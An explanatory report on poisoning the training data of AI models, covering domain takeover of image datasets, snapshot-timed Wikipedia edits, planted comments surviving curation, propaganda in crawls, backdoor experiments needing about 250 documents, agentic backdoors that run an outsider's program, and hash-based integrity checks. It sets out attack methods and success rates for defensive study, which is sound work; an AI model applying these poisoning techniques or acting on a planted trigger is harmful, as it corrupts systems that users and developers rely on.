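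To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one, returned an error message to every request, and counted visitors whose requests matched a full download. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted.

Researchers found no sign that anyone had poisoned a dataset by taking over a domain and changing the images it served. In one dataset for which they had the original images, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it was showing adverts. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed at least slightly within months, but none of the few thousand domains they examined looked malicious. Since so many images change for innocent reasons, a check that flags every change will mostly raise false alarms.

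These prices are several years old, but there doesn't seem to be a newer survey. Some maintainers have since added hashes, but three datasets that appeared in 2023, after the warning, came without them. Some maintainers also still distribute only a list of links. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding 100,000 images from one such dataset, Incidents1M. The downloading software rejected incomplete files and error pages saved under image names, and replaced dead links with other entries from the list. Those checks ensure that each file is an intact image, but they would not detect that a different intact image had replaced the original.

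Most text corpora are less exposed to this problem because publishers such as Common Crawl distribute the text itself. A domain's new owner can still post false text for the next crawl to collect, but in that case nobody had vouched for an earlier version.

Biologists face a similar risk when they order a cell line by name from a supplier whose stock has changed since the catalogue was written. In both cases, a comparison with a reference made from the original would reveal the change. But cells contaminate a stock by chance and reach whoever orders it, whereas someone buying domains can first read the dataset's captions and pick images that suit a purpose, as Carlini and colleagues did in a simulation on their own computers.

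### Edits timed to a snapshot

Vandalism that Wikipedia's editors soon undo can survive in a snapshot of the site, and Carlini and colleagues estimated how often someone could exploit this. At the time, Wikipedia made its snapshots on fixed dates and copied articles in a regular order, so an outsider could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers used 18 months of edit history to measure how long editors took to reverse unwanted changes, and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour.

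Combining the two, they estimated that if someone made one well-timed malicious edit to every article in English Wikipedia, at least 6.5% of those edits would end up in the snapshot. This figure is closer to the chance that a single edit succeeds than to the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could corrupt. They counted an edit as a failure whenever it might have come too late, which makes the estimate conservative. But they also chose the best timing with hindsight and ignored the limits and bans that would soon stop anyone editing on that scale.

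Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages examined, and the median was 8.2%. Their snapshots take less time to make and change less from one to the next, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers of models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

The system behind these figures has changed. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, now describes the old text snapshots as deprecated and directs users to a new kind of export. Staff have written on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker, that the old schedule of two database dumps a month has changed. Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for the new exports, so whether an outsider could still predict the timing is unclear.

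A timed edit is easier to find afterwards than most kinds of corruption, because Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from the full history of French Wikipedia, treats a revision as reverted if a later revision restores the exact text that came before it. A developer could use the same rule to find articles whose snapshot version was reverted soon after the snapshot. The rule would also flag honest disagreements between editors, and it would miss any false edit that nobody noticed. Delaying the snapshot's release would give editors more time to notice false edits.

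A snapshot of an open encyclopaedia, like a frozen vial of cells, preserves any contamination present on the day it was made. A fast-growing contaminant takes over more of a culture each day before freezing, while an encyclopaedia usually gets cleaner as editors work through recent changes. Stray cells also get in by chance, whereas a vandal who knows when the snapshot will be taken can edit a page just before it. The average time that vandalism stays online therefore helps in estimating the risk from random vandals, but is little use for estimating the risk from timed edits.

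### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let visitors add text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would survive curation and enter a finished corpus. They used saved pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl rather than posting on real websites. They replaced existing comments with short texts of their own (about 38 words on average) and processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

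Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters then removed most of the pages:

- 28.8% passed a set of rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked sites;
- 40.4% of those passed the tests for English;
- 47.1% of those passed a classifier for quality.

Only 5.5% passed all three, so the estimate for the whole process is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

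or about 0.13% of crawled pages.

This figure counts pages without comments as failures. On pages with comments, about 4% of the planted texts survived. Much of the loss also comes from discarding non-English pages, which doesn't protect an English corpus from comments on English pages.

Other factors make the estimate too high. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, only 23% accepted comments from people without an account. If those pages are typical, the overall figure falls to about 0.03% for someone who doesn't create accounts. Moderators and spam filters, which the simulation left out, would also remove some comments. The simulation covered only one pipeline, and other developers filter differently. A low survival rate is still a concern, because experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can change a model.

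The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, which was not significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. This makes sense because the filters score whole documents, and a few dozen words rarely change the score of a long page. It may also explain why having a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to get past the filters helped little.

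Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that had passed the filters and found that it removed strange strings much more reliably than plausible falsehoods. Rephrasing removed nearly all of the planted random characters, and an artificial trigger word survived in only 6.7% of documents, but claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%.

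Adverts also put outsiders' text on web pages, but those sold through automated exchanges don't seem to reach training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts in them. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the adverts, so nearly all the slots are empty. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read, and none of the remaining text came from advertisers. This protection is a side effect of how advertising works, and it doesn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page themselves.

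A page with a planted comment is like a cell culture with 1% HeLa contamination, which a standard DNA profile doesn't detect. The page's address, owner and date can be correct and nearly all of its text genuine, so a check would have to examine individual passages rather than whole pages. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately during extraction, or comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added.

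The analogy does not extend to growth. HeLa cells multiply until they dominate the flask, and by then a DNA test will easily detect them. A planted comment stays the same length, so an attacker who wants more planted text in the corpus has to post it on more pages, and no single page becomes obviously corrupt.

### Have real campaigns reached training data?

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Since then, suspicion has centred on the Pravda network, hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it machine-translated. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI systems rather than human readers.

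Meduza also reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers. This doesn't show that the articles were in any model's training data, because many chatbots search the web before answering. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, describes a journalist who published a fake article in February 2026 naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Chatbots were repeating the claim within about a day, too soon for them to have learned it through new training.

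*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, addresses the question more directly. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for material from several campaigns and state outlets. It then gave the opening sentence of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, to see whether the model would produce the rest.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
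|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Mostly too recent to test |
| Article on US "biolabs" in Ukraine from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| News site of Doppelgänger, a covert Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge, websites that present Chinese state media under other names | Pages saved without the article text | No |
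| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, 2023 | Saved with text | Almost word for word |

The model had clearly trained on the two texts it reproduced. But RT and CGTN published them openly, and nothing suggests that either was thinking of language models. The test also can't show that the copies came from Common Crawl, since other websites may have carried the same text. A failure to reproduce a text is weaker evidence, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times. Llama may have trained on some Doppelgänger pages that it can't repeat.

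DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and its results support this for state media in general. For the Pravda network, they show only that a crawler has saved the articles, which a developer could still filter out. Glassbridge's websites load their articles with scripts, so it failed for the same reason as the adverts.

Campaign material may also enter through sources that developers trust. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab reported that Wikipedia articles linked to Pravda sites. A developer who blocked every Pravda domain would still collect any claims that Wikipedia's editors had taken from those sites.

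The network's pages are hard to count because *pravda* means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and long-established newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia have it in their names. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found nearly two million documents from 2024 in Common Crawl on domains associated with the network, but classed only 2.68% of them as hardcore propaganda. About two thirds of all the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, so the count probably includes a lot of ordinary journalism. Biologists had the same kind of trouble when they searched the literature for a cell line called WISH.

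The evidence is much stronger for state media that governments produce for human readers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, with collections of Chinese news that the state had scripted or curated. In CulturaX, 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared five-word sequences with this news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models given the first half of a distinctive phrase from this material completed it correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. Matching word sequences can find state text republished on other websites, which a list of domains would miss.

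In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) applied a list of domains to FineWeb, a widely used corpus filtered from Common Crawl. State and public media never made up more than about 0.6% of the English pages. Within that group, the share of pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues classified outlets by their status in 2025, the year the US government's broadcasters, including Voice of America, moved from "independent" to "controlled". Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

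The rising share of pages from controlled outlets only partly resembles the overgrowth of a cell culture. These outlets did grow around 2016, when their pages more than doubled. But the sharp rise in their share after 2024 came mainly from independent publishers blocking crawlers, which cut those publishers' pages several-fold, as if the original cells had been removed rather than outgrown. This required no attacker. Detecting it requires counting sources over time, because a check of individual documents would find nothing wrong. An RT article labelled as an RT article is authentic.

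The same state output matters more in languages with less other text. In FineWeb's multilingual companion, state and public media supply 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. In Chinese, which has a much larger web, the share is 0.2%.

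## How little corruption is enough to change a model?

In experiments, adding 250 documents to the training data was enough to make language models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, even when the rest of the data ran to hundreds of billions of tokens. Training a model to take harmful actions seems to require many more documents. Corrupted data can also give a model false beliefs or change its preferences without any trigger, and these effects are harder to measure.

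### An experiment with 72 models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times.

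Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were intended to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. To test for this backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They then compared the continuations' perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

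Models of every size acquired the backdoor when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, and the increase in perplexity passed 200 by the end of training. No model acquired it with 100 documents, so the threshold for this behaviour lies somewhere between the two. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

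The same proportion of HeLa cells could take over a slower-growing culture within weeks, and a DNA profile would then show the replacement. Poisoned documents, however, do not multiply, and a backdoor can leave the rest of a model's behaviour almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard tests on a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model and on the original, and the scores differed by at most one percentage point.

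### Why the number of documents matters

If 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size, a larger training corpus is easier to attack because it offers more places to put them. Earlier studies described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models are safer because an attacker has to supply more text. At 0.1%, for example, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

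Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out, because they varied the amount of clean text without changing the size of the model. In a second, more direct test of dilution, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched about equally often, regardless of how much clean text came between those samples.

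Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned samples to learn the behaviour when many of them were packed into one batch. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of texts, and the researchers suggest that it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

Clean text may have little effect on a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger. A recipe or a news story gives the model no example of what to write after a phrase that occurs only in the poisoned text, so it doesn't contradict the poison. But if the poison is a false claim about a well-known fact, every true statement of that fact in the corpus contradicts it.

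Percentages do matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training data and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C ε<sup>a</sup>

where ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. In a simple theory, a would be 2. A well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in its error, and a little poison moves it sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Because the bottom is nearly flat, the error rises with the square of that distance, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme examples in the data could explain this. Whatever the exponent,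 general damage fades as the poison is diluted, so a check of overall quality could catch heavy corruption and still miss 250 documents.

### Is gibberish a fair test?

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study then, because a model that hasn't learned to refuse will continue harmful text anyway. But producing gibberish is also one of the simplest behaviours to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

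The best evidence on harmful behaviour comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They designed the poisoned data to make an agent download and run an outsider's program whenever a trigger appeared.

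When poison made up 0.1% of the data, the most effective version worked on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, so the command may have appeared in as few as 8% of single attempts. The trigger in that version was a name that can occur naturally in a user's file paths. A version triggered by a rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

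That dose was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, again within 32 attempts. This result came from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as many documents gave only 0.8%, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the unpoisoned models never produced the command. A few thousand documents can therefore make a model occasionally take a harmful action, but these results don't suggest that 250 would do so reliably.

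Some developers have put harmless triggers into larger models on purpose. *Gaperon* (2025) introduced English-French models in three sizes and used 25,600 poisoned samples for each of two language-switching triggers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, switched to French 91.2% of the time and to German 89.6%, and accuracy rose with size. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports inconsistent results with the German trigger in the 8-billion-parameter version, and attributes them to how little German the training data contained. A backdoor may work poorly if it relies on an ability the model has barely learned.

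Gaperon used a hundred times as many samples as Souly and colleagues' 250, so it doesn't test their threshold. *Apertus* (2025) includes a stricter test. It is a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 13 trillion tokens. The developers planted 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon. They also planted 50 conversations, each used twice, in which a trigger made the assistant reply in German. Their description of the experiment gives no results, but they published the planted texts, so anyone can test the models.

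### Shifting a preference without a trigger

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments would survive curation, also measured how such texts affect a model. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they used 40 texts as poison, making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, and kept another 20 for testing. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 51% to 57% of the time.

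The table shows how many percentage points the poison added. The last column gives the result after instruction tuning, in which a developer trains the model on examples of good answers.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
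| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, model size made little difference at the highest poisoning rate, but at the lowest rate the effect nearly quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest. But the larger models were also trained on more poisoned text at any given rate. Each model received about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest had 20 times as much text as the smallest.

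Comparing amounts of poison instead of percentages removes most of the difference. The smallest model at 0.01% was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points, and the largest at 0.001% was trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. With ten times as much poison, the two shifted by 18.6 and 18.7 points. All fifteen results before tuning lie close to a single curve when plotted against the number of poisoned tokens, and that curve rises and then levels off near 20 points. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share, even though the poisoned texts here had no trigger.

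The format of the text hardly mattered at this stage. The table's results come from texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Graf and colleagues also tried simple question-and-answer labels and no labels at all. At the 0.1% rate, all three formats shifted the models by 17 to 21 points before tuning.

### What later training removes

Before most people use a model, developers post-train it, usually with instruction tuning and then with methods that reward preferred or correct answers. Post-training on clean data might remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data, but experiments have given conflicting results.

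More pretraining on clean text weakened the German-switching backdoor in Pythia slowly and unevenly. In one run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took much more training than the last. The model also stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester would have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

Souly and colleagues then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned model to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. But the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to oppose it. The researchers say they have not assessed whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

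In Graf and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept 4% and 14%. At the two lower rates, the largest model kept about a fifth. When the poisoned texts had no labels, it kept none. The shifts that remained in the largest model in the other conditions were only two or three points, too small to rule out noise.

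Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Their most effective backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after instruction tuning and 92.7% after two more stages of clean post-training. It also worked more often in larger models, rising from 13.1% in the smallest to 51.9% and then 92.7%, although every model received the same amount of poison. Immediately after pretraining, the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so the backdoor hardly showed, and anyone who tested the model only at that stage could have concluded that it was safe.

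The difference may lie in what the clean examples cover. Instruction tuning gives a model many examples of balanced answers to ordinary questions, which could weaken a preference between two carmakers. It is unlikely to show the right response to a trigger the developer doesn't know about. This explanation fits an earlier study that Souly and colleagues cite. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors producing gibberish survived post-training, while most backdoors for unlocking harmful requests did not. Safety training teaches models to refuse such requests. The explanation is still uncertain because the experiments also differed in model size, dose and type of post-training.

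### Errors that a direct question misses

Unlike gibberish, a plausible falsehood doesn't alert the user that something is wrong. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that researchers continued training on false facts. One explained that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus", although helium has two.

Even an auditor who knows which fact to check may misjudge the damage. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight existing models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. After training on 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. The researchers then used the models in a game where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital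 was one of four named cities.

The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. But its overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers often led it to a third city. The program also sometimes switched to the false capital when the model still preferred the true one. With the smallest model and 500 statements per country, this happened in 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

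Correcting the fact didn't always fix the models' decisions. In one version of the experiment, further training on true statements made the poisoned models prefer the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But they scored 10.8% in the game, slightly worse than guessing, while models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same training. In another version, the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, and the corrected models scored 82.7%.

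Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. Facebook posts during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires said that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires stated that there had been arson arrests. The count was three after training on corrected posts and one after training on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so an auditor searching for it would have missed the other eight.

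The posts made up 1.76% of the additional training text, thousands of times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. The bushfire experiment therefore shows how a check can miss subtle harm, but not how few documents would cause that harm.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The poison in all these experiments is visible to someone who knows what to look for. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through data that doesn't mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, trained only on those lists, sometimes began naming cats as its favourite animal.

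*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The trait passed most strongly with add-ons of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The transfer also depended on the model receiving the same background instructions as in training. In one test, a student model chose wolves in 50.4% of answers with the original instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Pretraining adjusts all the parameters, so on this evidence subliminal learning looks like a poor way to corrupt a pretraining corpus.

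A later experiment complicates that conclusion. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, with no ordinary ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

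Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data don't show which one is linked to German, and training tends to link German to the task. The ordinary lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The effect was strong only when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated text alone didn't produce it.

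The effect also occurs without LoRA or hidden signals. Clarke and colleagues also trained all the parameters of a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. When they added correctly labeled copies of those digits without the patch, the share of other patched digits misclassified as 7 rose from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Nief and colleagues trained their students only on the teacher's lists, so their tests could have missed an effect that needs contrasting clean data. Nobody has yet shown this effect in pretraining. If it occurs there, a suspect batch of text will be harder to test than a suspect cell culture, which a laboratory can profile in isolation. A developer who trained a small model on the batch alone might see no effect, then create a backdoor by mixing the same batch into the full corpus.

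## What could serve as an identity test for a corpus?

An STR profile comes from the cells themselves, is short enough to compare with thousands of others, changes little as a culture grows, and is almost never shared by unrelated donors. No single test for text has all these properties, though the comparison with cells is only an analogy. A cryptographic hash is short and effectively unique to one version of a file, but a harmless edit changes it completely. A similarity score changes little after a harmless edit, but it also changes little when someone adds a few hundred poisoned documents. Both tests need a trustworthy earlier copy for comparison, and most of the web has none.

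### Hashes and hash trees

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code called a hash. It works through the file in blocks and mixes each one into the result so far, so a change anywhere affects the final hash. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry* that a secure hash function makes it very hard to find two files with the same hash, or to construct a file that produces a given hash. An attacker therefore can't reword a poisoned document to match the original's hash, even if they know exactly how the test works.

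A single hash of a whole corpus can show that something has changed, but not what. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, can locate the change. The curator hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. If someone alters the sixth of eight documents, the only hashes that change are its own, the one for documents 5–6, the one for documents 5–8, and the root. To find the altered document, a user compares the root of their copy with the root of the original, then compares the pair of hashes below, and follows the mismatch down to the document.

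The number of steps grows slowly with the size of the corpus. A tree over 260 million documents has about 28 levels, because 2<sup>28</sup> is roughly 268 million. To prove that a document belongs to the corpus, the curator only has to supply one neighbouring hash per level, less than a kilobyte in total. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes such proofs for training data, but notes that they establish only the integrity of the record, not that the training was done correctly.

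A hash can also cover a document's description. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), the bottom layer of the tree combines each sound recording's identifier, label and file hashes, so changing one label changes the root. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match.

Trees depend on the order of the documents, and developers usually shuffle their data and mix several sources before training. Gan and Ghodsi deal with this by using a lattice hash, which turns each item into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The order of addition makes no difference, so for two sets A and B with no items in common,

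LtHash(A ∪ B) = LtHash(A) + LtHash(B)

The Sentry software keeps a running total for each source as shuffled batches reach the graphics processor. At the end, it compares each total with one that the data provider has signed. On two small datasets, this was up to 180 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor. But the totals are complete only after the last batch, so a developer who checks the data while training on it in a single pass would learn of any tampering only when training was over. A total also can't show which item changed.

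### Harmless changes

Hashes work well for files that nobody has reason to edit, but less well for web content. Carlini and colleagues tested this with Conceptual Captions 3M, a list of captioned images published in 2018. They had a copy of the images downloaded that year and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

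The other 1.8 million had changed in some way. Most had probably been cropped, resized, converted to another format, or replaced with a sharper version, as website owners often do. A user who discarded every mismatch would be safe from substituted images but would keep only a third of the dataset. After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of LAION-400M provided hashes but made them optional. Carlini and colleagues explain that "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

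Standardising the data before hashing removes some false alarms. Sentry hashes an image's pixels rather than the stored file, so saving the same pixels in another file format doesn't change the hash. A text curator could standardise line endings and spacing, or hash only the main text of a page so that a new advert has no effect. But this only helps with harmless changes that someone anticipated. Resizing an image changes its pixels, and a new version of the extraction software may produce slightly different text from the same page.

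A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, when an image looks the same. One simple method shrinks the image to a small grey grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average. Two images count as matching if their hashes differ in only a few places. The COYO-700M dataset comes with perceptual hashes.

Perceptual hashes work well for accidental changes but not for attacks. An attacker can make small adjustments to a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches that of the original. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies showing that such hashes can be fooled, and conclude that switching to them would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

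Sound recordings raise the same problem, because saving a recording in another format changes the file but not the words. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) describes a system that computes a perceptual fingerprint for each short chunk of speech. It combines the chunks in a hash tree and signs the root, so a listener can check individual chunks. How well this resists a forger depends on how much someone can alter the speech without changing the fingerprint.

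### A similarity score for text

Curators already use a tolerant comparison to remove near-copies from a corpus. A common method cuts each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and treats the document as the set of its sequences. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

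Cell laboratories use a close relative of this measure. As Andrews and colleagues point out, the Tanabe score for comparing STR profiles is the same as the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Tanabe score (D) and Jaccard similarity (J) can each be calculated from the other, since J = D / (2 − D). A Tanabe score of 80% corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 67%, and the two measures always rank pairs in the same order. A laboratory checking a culture therefore does much the same calculation with alleles as a program looking for near-copies does with word sequences.

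Within a document, both measures depend on how much text has changed and ignore its meaning. A page of 1,000 words has 996 five-word sequences. Inserting the word "not" in the middle removes four of them and adds five new ones, so the Jaccard similarity is 992/1,001, or 0.99, assuming no sequence occurs twice. Adding a 38-word comment at the end instead, about the average length in Graf and colleagues' experiment on planted comments, gives 0.97. A program looking for near-copies would normally treat both altered pages as versions of the original.

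The same formula can compare whole corpora, with documents in place of alleles. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment trained on about 260 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, that would be 260 million documents. Adding 250 poisoned ones gives

D = (2 × 260,000,000) / (2 × 260,000,000 + 250) ≈ 0.9999995

The table compares this with other changes to the same corpus. An edited document counts as one document lost and one gained, because its hash no longer matches.

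| Change to a corpus of 260 million documents | Dice similarity |
|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents added | 0.9999995 |
| 125 documents edited harmlessly | 0.9999995 |
| 1% of documents edited harmlessly | 0.99 |
| 130 million unrelated documents added | 0.80 |

At the 80% threshold used for cell lines, a corpus could therefore pass with 130 million foreign documents in it. A threshold strict enough to reject 250 poisoned documents would also reject a copy in which 125 website owners had each corrected a spelling mistake. No threshold in between works, because the score measures only how much the corpus has changed, and normal drift can easily be thousands of times larger than the poison.

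The threshold works better for cells because a detectable contaminant usually adds several alleles to a list of about thirty. Even the CHP-212 mixture that passed had enough foreign alleles for an analyst to notice. In the corpus, only about one document in a million would be foreign.

Similarity scores are much better at showing that two corpora have a common origin than at detecting tampering. Comparing the 2018 and 2023 downloads of Conceptual Captions by exact hashes gives a Dice score of 2 × 1.1 / (3.3 + 2.9), or 35%. For cell lines, a score that low would suggest different donors, because unrelated people share many common alleles by chance. Two unrelated image collections would have almost no files in common, so 35% is strong evidence that both downloads came from the same list, despite the drift. The score doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the files that don't match.

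A list of differences is more useful than a score. If nothing else has changed, comparing the hashes of individual documents will pick out all 250 additions. But if the corpus has drifted as much as Conceptual Captions, any substituted images would be among 1.8 million changed ones, and someone would still have to work out which changes were harmful.

### A reference without a donor

Hashes share a weakness with STR reference profiles. If the original was already corrupt, every later copy will still match it.

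Biologists can sometimes check a reference profile by testing the donor's own tissue. Common Crawl has no equivalent, because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, there is no trusted earlier snapshot of the pages and no curator who could recognise malicious edits. Web pages can also legitimately change by any amount between versions, so a large change isn't suspicious in itself.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, reaches the same conclusion about web-crawled data. It advises organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid such data until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

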